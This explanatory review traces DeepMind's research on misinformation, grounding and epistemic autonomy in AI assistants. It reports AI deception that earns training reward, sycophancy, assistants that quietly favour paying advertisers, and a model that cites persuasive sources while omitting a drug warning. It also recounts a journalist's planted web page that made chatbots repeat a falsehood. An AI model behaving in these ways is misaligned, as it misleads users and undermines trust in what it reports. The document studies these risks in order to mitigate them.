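# False information and epistemic autonomy in AI assistants: from DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy to agentic assistants

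## What do factuality, grounding and epistemic autonomy mean?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a computer system that converses with a person in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them. People now ask assistants things they used to look up with a search engine or ask a professional, and researchers have two main worries about this. The first is that the answers can be false or misleading. The second is that someone who gets most of their information from one fluent source may stop comparing and checking, and a population that relies on a few such sources may come to think alike. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, lists false and misleading output among six kinds of harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses how depending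 on assistants affects people's judgement.

Several terms in this field sound interchangeable but mean different things. For example, an answer can have a source and still be false, and a reader can believe something true without good reason.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Every current assistant has a language model at its core, a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a model that receives the words "Someone opened the..." and has to estimate whether "door" or "chair" is likelier to follow. The model outputs a probability for each word it could add. A sampling rule then picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

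P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the words that actually came next in the training text receive higher probability. Much of that text is accurate, so the parameters come to store a lot of information about the world. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or "memory" in everyday terms. But the formula does not measure truth. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which presents a test of how well models stick to a document, the training objective may teach a model facts, but it directly encourages generally plausible text.

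A model at this stage only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers have people read sample conversations and mark which replies are good. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks as a score, and adjust the first model's parameters so that its replies score higher. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score measures what raters approve of, which matches accuracy only as far as they can tell accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Gabriel and colleagues cite evidence that people label examples wrongly when the task is too hard for them, so raters may well mark a confident error on a specialist topic as good.

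In a system with retrieval, the program sends a query to a search engine or a document store before the model answers, and places the passages that come back in the model's input. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) calls this "retrieve-then-read". The model's parameters don't change, and it still predicts one word after another, but it now predicts from the passages as well as the question. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built an early example, GopherCite, which passed the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a model with 280 billion parameters. Retrieval made it possible to attempt questions whose right answer changes after training ends, such as who won the most medals at the last Winter Olympics. The model can still use what it learned in training, so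 an answer may come from the pages, from the parameters, or from a mixture that is hard to untangle afterwards.

### Misinformation and disinformation

Intent distinguishes disinformation from misinformation. Weidinger and colleagues use "disinformation" for false information created to mislead, and "misinformation" when there is no explicit intent to mislead. Gabriel and colleagues instead use "misinformation" for false information in general, and "disinformation" for the spread of false or misleading information with the explicit intention of causing harm.

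The broader sense of misinformation suits assistants better because it avoids the contested question of whether a language model can intend anything. In this sense, misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Disinformation is the part of it that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. If an assistant finds a propagandist's web page in a search and repeats its disinformation, the user receives the same falsehood, even though nobody may have intended to deceive that particular user.

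The word "misleading" matters in the definition because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, information that isn't strictly false can still produce a harmful false belief by leaving out something critical.

Hallucination is a separate idea that concerns where a statement comes from as much as whether it is true. The term usually refers loosely to a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* defines it more strictly as text without a basis in either the training data or the input documents. Under that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is wrong but is not hallucinating. Two studies may therefore report very different hallucination rates partly because they define the term differently.

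### Factuality and grounding

An answer is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, and grounded if it is supported by particular documents, whether the user supplied them or the system retrieved them. The survey *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the two by what a claim must trace back to, which is commonly agreed world knowledge for factuality and a knowledge base of the user's choosing for grounding. In one of its examples, a healthcare company wants its chatbot to answer only from articles the company considers authoritative. If one of those articles contains an error, a perfectly grounded chatbot will repeat it.

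An answer can be factual without being grounded, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model is given a passage about the Eiffel Tower and asked where the tower stands. Comparing its answer with the world tests factuality, while comparing it with the passage tests grounding.

| Passage places the tower in | Model answers | Factual? | Grounded in the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
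| Rome | Rome | No | Yes |
| Rome | Paris | Yes | No |
| Rome | Berlin | No | No |

A true answer from memory, with no document in the input, is like the third row in that it is factual but gives the reader no source to inspect. The top row is difficult for researchers to interpret because the model might have read the answer in the passage or remembered it. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) avoids this problem with Fakepedia, a collection of passages that all imply something false. The grounded answer to a Fakepedia question is always wrong, so a model that gives it must have taken it from the passage. Whether the grounded or the factual answer is more useful depends on the task. "Rome" is right in a summary of a novel that moves the tower to Rome, but it doesn't help a tourist who wants to visit the tower.

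The second row has occurred outside the laboratory. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC journalist Germain described how he spent 20 minutes getting ChatGPT and Google's AI to state that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He had put a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* recounts, and the systems used it as a source. Their answers were faithful to the page but false. The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the episode as an incident rather than a hazard in *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). The case shows only that this can happen. Gizmodo noted that there was almost no search interest in the topic, which makes it easy for a single page to dominate, and a question with thousands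 of competing pages would presumably be harder to capture.

An answer can be false even when it quotes an honest page. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from models. Human raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers to be both plausible and supported by the accompanying quotation. When raters compared the answers, without the quotations, to reference answers, they judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. The gap is probably wider than it would be in ordinary use, because the test uses trick questions and a strict standard of literal truth, but it is too large to be explained by rating noise.

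Test designers have therefore begun to score these abilities separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has different tests for answers from a model's internal knowledge, answers with search, answers from a given document, and answers to questions about images. A single accuracy figure would not show which of these a model is bad at.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues used "grounding" differently, to mean a link between language and the non-linguistic world. Whether the sentence "the sun is shining" is true depends on where and when someone says it, and text alone does not supply that context. An assistant that quotes a weather page correctly is grounded in the documentary sense but may not be grounded in the 2021 sense. Work on retrieval and citation almost always uses the documentary sense.

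### Epistemic autonomy

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form, check and revise beliefs for their own reasons. *Playing with the dials of belief* defines it more briefly as the capacity to decide for oneself what to believe and how to inquire. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can rely on others and still be epistemically autonomous. On a moderate view, which Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* takes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, a person can rely on someone else's judgement provided they have independent reasons to think it is likely to be correct and they weigh it against contrary evidence.

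### One everyday question

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back. The answer should include a warning, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

The answer itself may be wrong. A model without retrieval might produce "Yes, at the usual dose" because sentences like that often follow questions about common painkillers. A model with retrieval might have the correct leaflet in its input but leave the warning out of its summary. The answer would then mislead, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

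An assistant may also accurately report a bad source. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a medical parallel to the hot-dog page, in which researchers published information about an invented disease and chatbots then presented it as real. Restricting an assistant to trusted sources helps up to a point, but Menick and colleagues doubted that it could be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no approved list would cover every claim people want to ask about.

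The remaining weak point is the reader's habit of checking. A search engine returns a ranked list, and *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and human thinking, argues that such lists implicitly encouraged people to compare sources and assess their credibility. An assistant searches, evaluates and synthesises the sources before it replies, so the reader sees a conclusion without the choices that led to it. Gabriel and colleagues expected that people who came to trust a personalised assistant might believe its information even when it was false. In 2024 this was a forecast, supported indirectly by research on whom people believe.

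Checking the source catches some kinds of fault better than others. A patient who opens the leaflet the answer drew on will spot the missing warning. But if the source is false, opening it only confirms the mistake, as anyone who clicked through to Germain's website would have found. To discover that kind of mistake, the patient needs a second, independent source, most obviously a pharmacist.

A patient who asks the pharmacist also relies on someone else, but need not lose any autonomy by doing so. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* offers a useful standard for how much a person must know. To make his own decision about a vasectomy, a man has to know that it will leave him infertile, which he may learn from an expert, but he does not need to know the biomechanics of sperm production. By the same standard, the warfarin patient has to know that the combination can cause bleeding,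 but not the pharmacology. On Scanlon's condition, the patient should also have some reason to trust whoever told them. A patient who accepts an assistant's correct warning without such a reason has a true belief this time, but no way of noticing when the next answer is wrong.

### The DeepMind documents in order

Four publications from DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) show how the subject developed. Iason Gabriel worked on the first, third and fourth, and Nahema Marchal is listed first on both the 2024 report's chapter on misinformation and the 2026 paper.

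- **2021:** Weidinger and colleagues publish a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models, with misinformation as one of its six areas.
- **2022:** Menick and colleagues present GopherCite, which backs each answer with a verbatim quotation and can decline to answer.
- **2024:** Gabriel and colleagues examine assistants that plan and act for their users, including what such assistants might do to shared knowledge.
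- **2026:** Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, turn to systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and, by acting, change the information that everyone else relies on.

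## How did DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy classify false and misleading outputs?

Weidinger and colleagues wrote their taxonomy between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had little evidence about ordinary users, so they grouped risks largely by how the harm arises. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrated most of them with a short fictitious exchange. Their misinformation area covers harm from a model that assigns high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality text.

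### Three harms from false information

The simplest harm is that a user comes to believe something false. In the paper's example, a user asks how traffic rules differ between Britain and India, and the model replies that people drive on the left in India and on the right in Britain, which is wrong about Britain. A false answer can also make users more confident in unfounded opinions they already hold.

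Material harm follows when someone acts on bad information. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a sudden headache, nausea and double vision put their health at risk, and gets the answer that they are probably just hungover. The symptoms are those of an aneurysm and need emergency care. Errors outside medicine and law can also count, such as the wrong traffic rule if it led the user to cause an accident in Britain.

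The remaining harm is that a model may lead someone to act unethically or illegally. In one example, a user says they and their wife never stop fighting, and the model cites an invented study in which "physical escalation" helped in 65% of cases.

Weidinger and colleagues labelled all three harms "observed", but most of their evidence was about model outputs rather than real users who came to harm. For material harm, they cited a test by doctors in which a chatbot built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, advised a fictitious patient to commit suicide. For unethical acts, they cited a test in which GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues, such as honesty, to descriptions of actions.

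The taxonomy put deliberate disinformation under malicious uses and labelled it "anticipated", even though a student had already used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of the technology site Hacker News. Over-reliance, also labelled "anticipated", came under human-computer interaction harms, with the example of a chatbot that claims to be a qualified therapist.

Sorting by cause helps in choosing a remedy, since better training data, for example, won't stop someone from using a model to write propaganda. But it also splits single events across risk areas. If a patient follows wrong advice about warfarin because the chatbot sounded like a doctor, the error belongs to one area and the misplaced trust to another. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) raises a different objection, that such taxonomies are too broad for judging a particular application.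 False information may be a greater risk when someone asks about politics than when they want help with a story.

### Why a likely sentence may be false

The paper's main explanation for false outputs is that likely text is not always true. Training text from the web contains mistakes and propaganda, as well as novels and jokes that were never meant as fact. A sentence about dragons behind a mountain range is fine in a fantasy story, but the models of 2021 did not reliably keep such material out of factual answers.

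Removing every false sentence from the training text would not stop a model from producing false ones. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model trained on true sentences such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It might well give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which may be false. A very crude model that predicted the next word only from "owns a" would give "car" and "cat" a probability of one half each, whoever the owner is, because each follows those words once in the training text. Real models also use the name, but they still generalise from similar sentences. They could not write correct new sentences otherwise, so developers can't simply remove this source of error.

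Wording is also a poor guide to truth. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are worded almost identically, and the paper cites Kassner and Schütze, who found that two earlier models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably distinguish such pairs. The same sentence can also be true or false depending on context, as with "Obama is president," which was true in 2015 and false in 2018.

These arguments give good reason to expect some errors, but no estimate of how many. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to fully solve the problem, and they also had experimental evidence for this.

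### Did larger models become less truthful?

The evidence came from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark later used to test GopherCite. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions target what the authors call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. Other errors are ordinary failures to learn. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, and a larger model should do better. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. A larger model may repeat this superstition more readily because it has learned its training text better.

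To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Human judges separately scored whether an answer was informative. A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness.

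The table below shows GPT-3's scores by model size with the standard prompt. The last column is the informative share minus the share that was both true and informative.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
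| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The larger models were less truthful but gave no fewer useful true answers. The smallest model was more truthful because about 23% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with only 2% of the largest model's. The share of specific, false answers, which are the most likely to mislead someone, grew with model size.

Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions to make the largest GPT-3 fail, which might partly explain its low score. On the 380 questions they had not tried on it, it scored slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, though still worse than the smallest. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used in the selection, also got worse with size. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, the larger models did better. So the decline with size was real,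 but limited to questions about popular misconceptions.

Larger models were not always less truthful. In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues reported that truthfulness rose again, though slowly, at the largest sizes of Anthropic's model, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla, which was smaller than Gopher but learned from much more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA and Gopher 29.5%, when neither saw example answers first. Both models learned by predicting text, so better training of the same kind could improve truthfulness.

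*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 models from 16 families, before any training on human feedback. In most families, truthfulness fell as small models became more capable and rose with capability in larger ones. The turning point ranged from about 0.1 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and families trained on carefully selected text showed no decline. These turning points are uncertain. For the best-studied family, the estimate is 3.5 billion parameters, with a range from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the family's largest model, at 12 billion. Still, the broad pattern fits both the 2021 result and the later recovery.

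Lin and colleagues had expected more from fine-tuning, meaning further training towards a goal other than imitating web text, but the results have been mixed. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, improved on the original GPT-3. However, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that TruthfulQA accuracy fell by an average of 25% after preference training in the models it covers. Most of the fall came from the preliminary step, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. Longer reasoning does not always improve truthfulness either. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) reports that, across nine models that take images as well as text, the reasoning versions were less truthful than the chat versions when the images were misleading.

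### Can a more accurate model be more dangerous?

Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time. People would learn to rely heavily on the 99% model, so its rare mistakes would have more serious consequences.

Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, and an error does harm only if the user acts on the answer without checking it. Users do this with 90% of the 99% model's answers but only 1% of the 50% model's. The number of harmful errors is the number of answers times the error rate times the unchecked share:

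99% model: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9

50% model: 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 5

The more accurate model does more harm here, but only because its users are 90 times as likely to act on its answers without checking them. Its error rate is 50 times lower, so any difference in reliance smaller than 50-fold would reverse the result. Even if users trusted every answer, the 99% model could cause at most 10 harmful errors per 1,000 answers. The 50% model would cause more than that if people trusted more than 2% of its answers. The argument therefore holds only if people recognise a bad model and almost entirely stop believing it, which is doubtful when the model writes fluently. The taxonomy cites research by Kim and Sundar, who found that people were more inclined to believe information from chatbots that seemed more human.

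A small gain in accuracy would also change the result. At 99.5% accuracy and the same 90% reliance, the better model would cause 4.5 harmful errors and again be the safer of the two.

The calculation leaves out some things that support the argument. People may take higher-stakes questions to a model they trust. If each of the 99% model's errors did ten times as much damage, users would only have to rely on it more than five times as much for it to do more harm overall. The calculation also assumes that users check answers at random, but they probably check the ones that look odd, and a very good model's remaining mistakes may not look odd.

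The more accurate model also has greater benefits. In the example, users of the 99% model act on 891 correct answers, while users of the 50% model act on five. If people would otherwise have taken the 900 questions on which they trusted the 99% model to a source that is wrong 3% of the time, the model has reduced their errors from 27 to nine. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left benefits out of their analysis, so their claim about hazard doesn't imply that people would be better off with the less accurate model.

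The argument is more convincing when the two models are close in accuracy. If one is right 98% of the time and the other 99%, unchecked use only has to more than double for harmful errors to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a version that doesn't depend on exact figures. When users see that a model is right about subjects they know, they trust it more, which makes its hallucinations more dangerous. Lin and colleagues made the related point that deliberately deceptive models have to be wrong fairly rarely, or people will quickly stop trusting them.

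### Deception without intent

The 2021 taxonomy suggests that "deception" may be the best word for a model's output causing a false belief. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, March 2021), which shares several authors with the taxonomy, uses a narrower definition adapted from research on animal signals. A system deceives a person if the person responds to its signal in a way that would be appropriate if X were true, X is false, and the response benefits the system. The system doesn't need beliefs or intentions, and "benefit" can mean a higher score on whatever its developers trained it to maximise.

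By this definition, the wrong answer about British traffic is an error if nothing rewards the model for giving it. If human raters preferred confident answers and rated this one highly during training, it could count as deception. The distinction is useful because developers can't eliminate every error but can change what they reward. Kenton and colleagues also counted withholding information and telling white lies that help the user as deception.

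One remedy the DeepMind researchers considered was debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They thought the systems might have to retrieve and cite evidence for this to hold. They also recognized that rewarding a system for being convincing could backfire, since a simple lie is sometimes easier to believe than a complicated truth.

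### Early concerns about shared beliefs

Weidinger and colleagues also worried about how models might affect a whole society's beliefs. A model may present a majority opinion as fact, partly because its training text underrepresents accounts that people passed on orally, wrote in less common languages or could not publish because of censorship. The method used to choose each next word can make this worse. If 60% of the text on a disputed event supports one account and 40% supports another, a model that always picks the most likely continuation could give the first account every time.

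A model's knowledge may also be fixed when training ends, so that it keeps repeating what people believed before a later discovery. If many people receive false information, they may come to distrust shared sources altogether, which would make democratic decisions harder. In 2021 these were inferences from how models work, without measurements of what users went on to believe.

### What changed in the 2022 version

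In June 2022, DeepMind's researchers presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They reduced the three misinformation harms to two by treating unethical acts as a form of material harm, and no longer described a false belief caused by a model as "deception". They relabelled disinformation as "observed", while over-reliance remained "anticipated".

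The comparison between 99% and 50% was replaced by a milder remark that better outputs on some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation on others. This remark is close to the reasoning OpenAI published a year later, and it does not depend on assuming a 50-fold difference in trust.

The authors also softened their view of model size. They acknowledged that larger models did better on factual questions overall and listed greater size among the mitigations, but thought it would probably not be enough. They also listed retrieval, references for individual statements, and models that give no answer on sensitive subjects.

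## What did DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants add?

In April 2024, Gabriel and colleagues published a report of about 200 pages on assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for their users. Such systems had only begun to appear in late 2023, so there were few studies of how people lived with them. The authors instead drew on older research on persuasion, trust and social media to ask what might follow if assistants became part of daily life. They acknowledged that many of their claims were conjectures that still needed experiments.

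### From a false sentence to a lasting relationship

The 2021 taxonomy mostly covered single outputs, such as a wrong answer about British traffic, while the 2024 report focuses more on effects that build up over months of use. Gabriel and colleagues described using a search engine as asking a question and getting an answer, whereas an assistant can hold long conversations and remember earlier ones. They noted that people usually come to trust one another through this kind of repeated contact over a long period.

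In the earlier example, a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen. If the patient asks only once, it matters most that the answer includes the bleeding warning. But if the same assistant has booked the patient's appointments and planned their meals for a year without a noticeable mistake, the patient may have stopped checking what it does, and so would not check the next answer either, whether or not it is right.

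Gabriel and colleagues distinguished competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do a task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant and its developer act in the user's interest. They gave the example of a user who thinks an assistant books holidays to suit the user's tastes, when it actually favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Everything the assistant says about a hotel could be accurate, so a factuality test would not reveal the problem.

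In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Gabriel told Hendrix (2024) that people who open up to a human-like assistant also place a lot of trust in the company that makes it, and may later be reluctant to stop using the assistant. Gabriel added that early evidence from users of the companion app Replika suggested such bonds were not necessarily harmful.

### How an assistant could change what people believe

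In a chapter on influence, Gabriel and colleagues distinguished rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, from manipulation, which typically bypasses their reasoning. They described features of assistants that could lead people to accept a claim without good reasons. Three of these are directly relevant to factual questions: perceived trustworthiness, perceived knowledgeability and personalisation.

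People more readily believe a speaker who seems trustworthy or seems to know more than they do, and they may respond to an assistant in the same way. An assistant that writes fluently in many styles and learned from an enormous body of text can seem to know more than it does. Personalisation makes answers more useful as users reveal more about themselves, which may lead them to trust the assistant's information more generally.

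None of these features depends on whether a claim is true, so they would help a reliable assistant correct people's mistakes and an unreliable one spread them.

Much of the supporting research was about how people respond to other people, but the report's chapter on trust includes some evidence that people may respond differently to assistants. It cites a 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley, which found that trust in physical robots tends to start low and grow with experience, while trust in virtual assistants and AI built into other software tends to start high and fall, possibly because people expect too much at first. Long use could therefore make people more careful. However, the review covers systems much weaker than those of 2026, which give users fewer reasons to be disappointed. Other research in the chapter suggests that friendly, responsive behaviour can increase emotional trust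 even when a system is unreliable.

### Four risks to shared information

The chapter on misinformation applies these ideas to public knowledge. The simplest risk is that people become more susceptible to false information. Gabriel and colleagues noted that people readily believe what they hear from friends and relatives. Users might come to trust an assistant in the same way if it seems competent and familiar. They might then stop questioning what it tells them, and would believe its errors when it hallucinates. People who don't know how an assistant produces or summarises text are more vulnerable, because they don't know what kinds of mistake to look for.

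People may rely on an assistant because of how they feel about it, whereas in the 2021 argument about a model that is right 99% of the time, they relied on the model because it was usually right. Trust could therefore grow without any gain in accuracy, and harmful errors would grow in proportion.

Entrenchment, the hardening of views a person already holds, begins with how developers train assistants. Human feedback rewards answers that people like, and an assistant may also have data about a user's behaviour. It could learn from both to give answers that fit the user's political views and leave out inconvenient facts. People already tend to interpret information in favour of what they believe, so a steady supply of agreeable answers could make them surer of their views and harder to correct. The authors warned of "epistemic fragmentation", in which people no longer share an understanding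 of reality or engage with each other's beliefs. They also imagined people who let an assistant guide their political choices, or even vote for them, and lose the ability to take part in political debate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports experimental support for one step in this argument, finding that information shaped by a user's hypotheses made the user more confident in them but no closer to the truth.

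Another risk is that if many people use assistants to write and publish large volumes of text, the web may fill with material of doubtful quality. Readers would then find it harder to identify reliable sources, might begin to doubt all of them, and might turn to an assistant to sort through the material. If large numbers of people come to depend on assistants in this way, the variety of information and ideas could fall, which is called homogenisation. Gabriel and colleagues gave this last step only one sentence, and it holds only if different people's assistants draw on similar models or sources. Marchal and colleagues later tied the risk to the data that an AI agent can access and the information it retrieves.

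The remaining risk requires someone who means to mislead. A propagandist could take control of an assistant that people already trust and use it to nudge them towards a view over many conversations. People are more likely to believe false information they meet often, and less likely to change their minds after a correction. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since an assistant talks to each person separately and words its answers differently each time. Propagandists could also use their own assistants to fake grassroots support for a cause, which would not require their targets to trust an assistant.

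The evidence for this risk was mixed in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had got language models to write persuasive misinformation in 78 of 100 test cases, but this did not show that readers would believe it. In experiments that Gabriel and colleagues cited, AI-written arguments changed people's opinions on issues such as restrictions on assault weapons, although outside an experiment people also hear arguments from the other side.

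### Can people drift apart and become more alike?

Entrenchment would push people apart, while homogenisation would expose them to the same ideas. The chapter itself contains this tension, because its sentence on homogenisation is about reliance on personalised assistants. If an assistant tailors its answer on immigration to each user, those users can't all get the same answer.

Both effects could occur at once if they apply to different things. Assistants might give everyone the same account of how vaccines work but tailor their answers about taxes to each user. They might also send everyone to the same few websites but emphasise different facts from those sites to different users.

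Even on a single question, opinions can become both less varied and more divided. Suppose six people rate their views on a scale from 0 to 10 as 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The lower three average 3 and the upper three average 7. If assistants move everyone in the lower group to 2 and everyone in the upper group to 8, the number of different opinions falls from six to two, while the gap between the group averages grows from 4 to 6. Researchers would find polarisation if they measured only the gap, and homogenisation if they counted only the different opinions.

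The two effects could also occur at different scales. In their conclusion, Gabriel and colleagues raised the possibility that assistants would favour Western values and make values more alike across cultures. That could happen even as people within each country grew further apart politically.

Less personalisation should reduce entrenchment, but it also means more people get the same answer, including the same mistake.

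### Lost skills and autonomy

People could also become less independent without acquiring any false beliefs. Gabriel and colleagues warned that if assistants provide quick answers and do tasks for people, users may have less need to develop skills or think critically, and may come to feel less competent and trust themselves less. The chapter on relationships also discusses sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Someone whose AI companion always agrees with them has little reason to question their own assumptions.

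These are concerns about what philosophers call epistemic autonomy, but that phrase does not appear in the chapters on influence, relationships, trust or misinformation. The authors mostly wrote about "autonomy", which they explained as a capacity for self-governance, or roughly as acting on one's own motives. They used "cognitive autonomy" when discussing manipulation in the chapter on influence, and "reliance" and "overreliance" elsewhere. When they discussed homogenising in the misinformation chapter, they meant that the information and ideas people encounter become more alike, which may or may not change what people believe.

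The difference in wording matters in practice. The authors borrowed a test of valid consent from medical ethics, which requires that a person be able to decide, be free from coercion and know the relevant facts. Someone who knows that an assistant makes mistakes and freely accepts its answers would meet this test, yet would have given up much of the checking and revising that epistemic autonomy involves. An assistant could therefore respect a user's choices while the user's judgement got worse.

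The claims about dependence are also conditional. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that people would risk giving up personal agency if they relied heavily on assistants for decisions. They did not predict that ordinary use would have this effect, or say how much reliance counts as heavy. They also thought assistants could support autonomy by supplying relevant information, checking disputed claims and encouraging people to reflect on what they read.

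### Doubts about the influence of misinformation

Gabriel and colleagues were persuaded by evidence that misinformation had stoked racial hatred in Myanmar and discredited public health advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. But they acknowledged that some scholars think others have exaggerated how common it is on social media. They also wrote that researchers had not yet settled whether or how online misinformation shapes political beliefs.

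The closest precedent for a personalised assistant is probably the recommender system, the software that chooses what each person sees on a social media site. The authors cited recent studies in which these systems strongly affected what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political beliefs.

These doubts weaken the case for some risks more than others. Extra false pages on the web do little harm if few people read or believe them. The studies of recommender systems also give some reason to doubt that tailored answers will entrench people's views, although the report predicts that a human-like assistant will be more convincing than a feed. The doubts apply less to the danger of trusting an assistant too much. Someone who asks an assistant whether two drugs are safe together needs the answer to make a decision, unlike someone scrolling through a feed, who can ignore a false headline.

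### The proposed safeguards

Gabriel and colleagues proposed technical measures and policies. They also identified the difficulties in the table below, except those for source evaluation and data voids.

| Safeguard | How it should help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cite sources for factual claims | Users can check the claims | A model may choose sources because they persuade |
| Evaluate sources better | Assistants rely less on untrustworthy pages | Developers need a workable test of trustworthiness |
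| Flag data voids, topics with little reliable information | Users learn that the evidence is thin | The model has to notice what is missing |
| Limit functions, for example by blocking political opinions | Assistants have fewer chances to push a view | Models may develop abilities that developers did not plan |
| Limit personalisation | Users see more than one side of an issue | An assistant that remembers less may be less useful |
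| Prompt critical thinking | Users pause and consider other sources | Prompts that aren't transparent may undermine autonomy |
| Detect and watermark AI-generated content | People can recognise synthetic material | Detectors do poorly on short texts and in languages other than English |
| Ban political uses | Campaigns can't use assistants to persuade voters | Bans may favour incumbents and are hard to enforce |
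| Require transparency, including labels on AI content | People know what they are reading and how developers test for bias | A Californian law on disclosing bots drew criticism for weak enforcement |
| Educate the public | People get better at checking answers | Researchers had yet to test some methods against personalised assistants |

Some of these measures, such as detecting AI-written text, were far from ready. Gabriel and colleagues reported that OpenAI's detector recognised only 26% of AI-written English texts in one test and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 texts were AI-written, the detector would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false. If half the texts were AI-written, about a quarter of its warnings would be false.

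In the chapter on influence, the authors suggested some safeguards that were more about presentation. An assistant could use less authoritative language, remind users of its limitations and show when an answer came from a search engine. Users could also highlight a passage to see web sources on the same claim. This goes further than ordinary citation because it could turn up pages that disagree with the answer.

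The authors' main reservation about citation, given in a footnote, was that a more advanced model might select the sources people would find persuasive, so a list of sources might not be enough to establish accuracy. Training could encourage this if human raters rewarded answers whose sources looked convincing. In the warfarin case, an assistant might say that ibuprofen is safe for most healthy adults and cite a real article that supports this claim. A patient who opened the article would not learn that the assistant had also retrieved the warfarin leaflet, with its warning about bleeding, and left it out.

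## How many people get information from assistants, and how often is it wrong?

Many of the risks that Gabriel and colleagues described depend on people getting much of their information through assistants. More than a billion people now use an assistant, but surveys suggest that very few use one as their main source of news.

### Users and main sources

OpenAI said at its developer conference in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The totals overlap and include people who used the assistants only for tasks such as writing emails. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages from consumer accounts and found that about 24% were requests for information by mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Roughly another 29% asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring.

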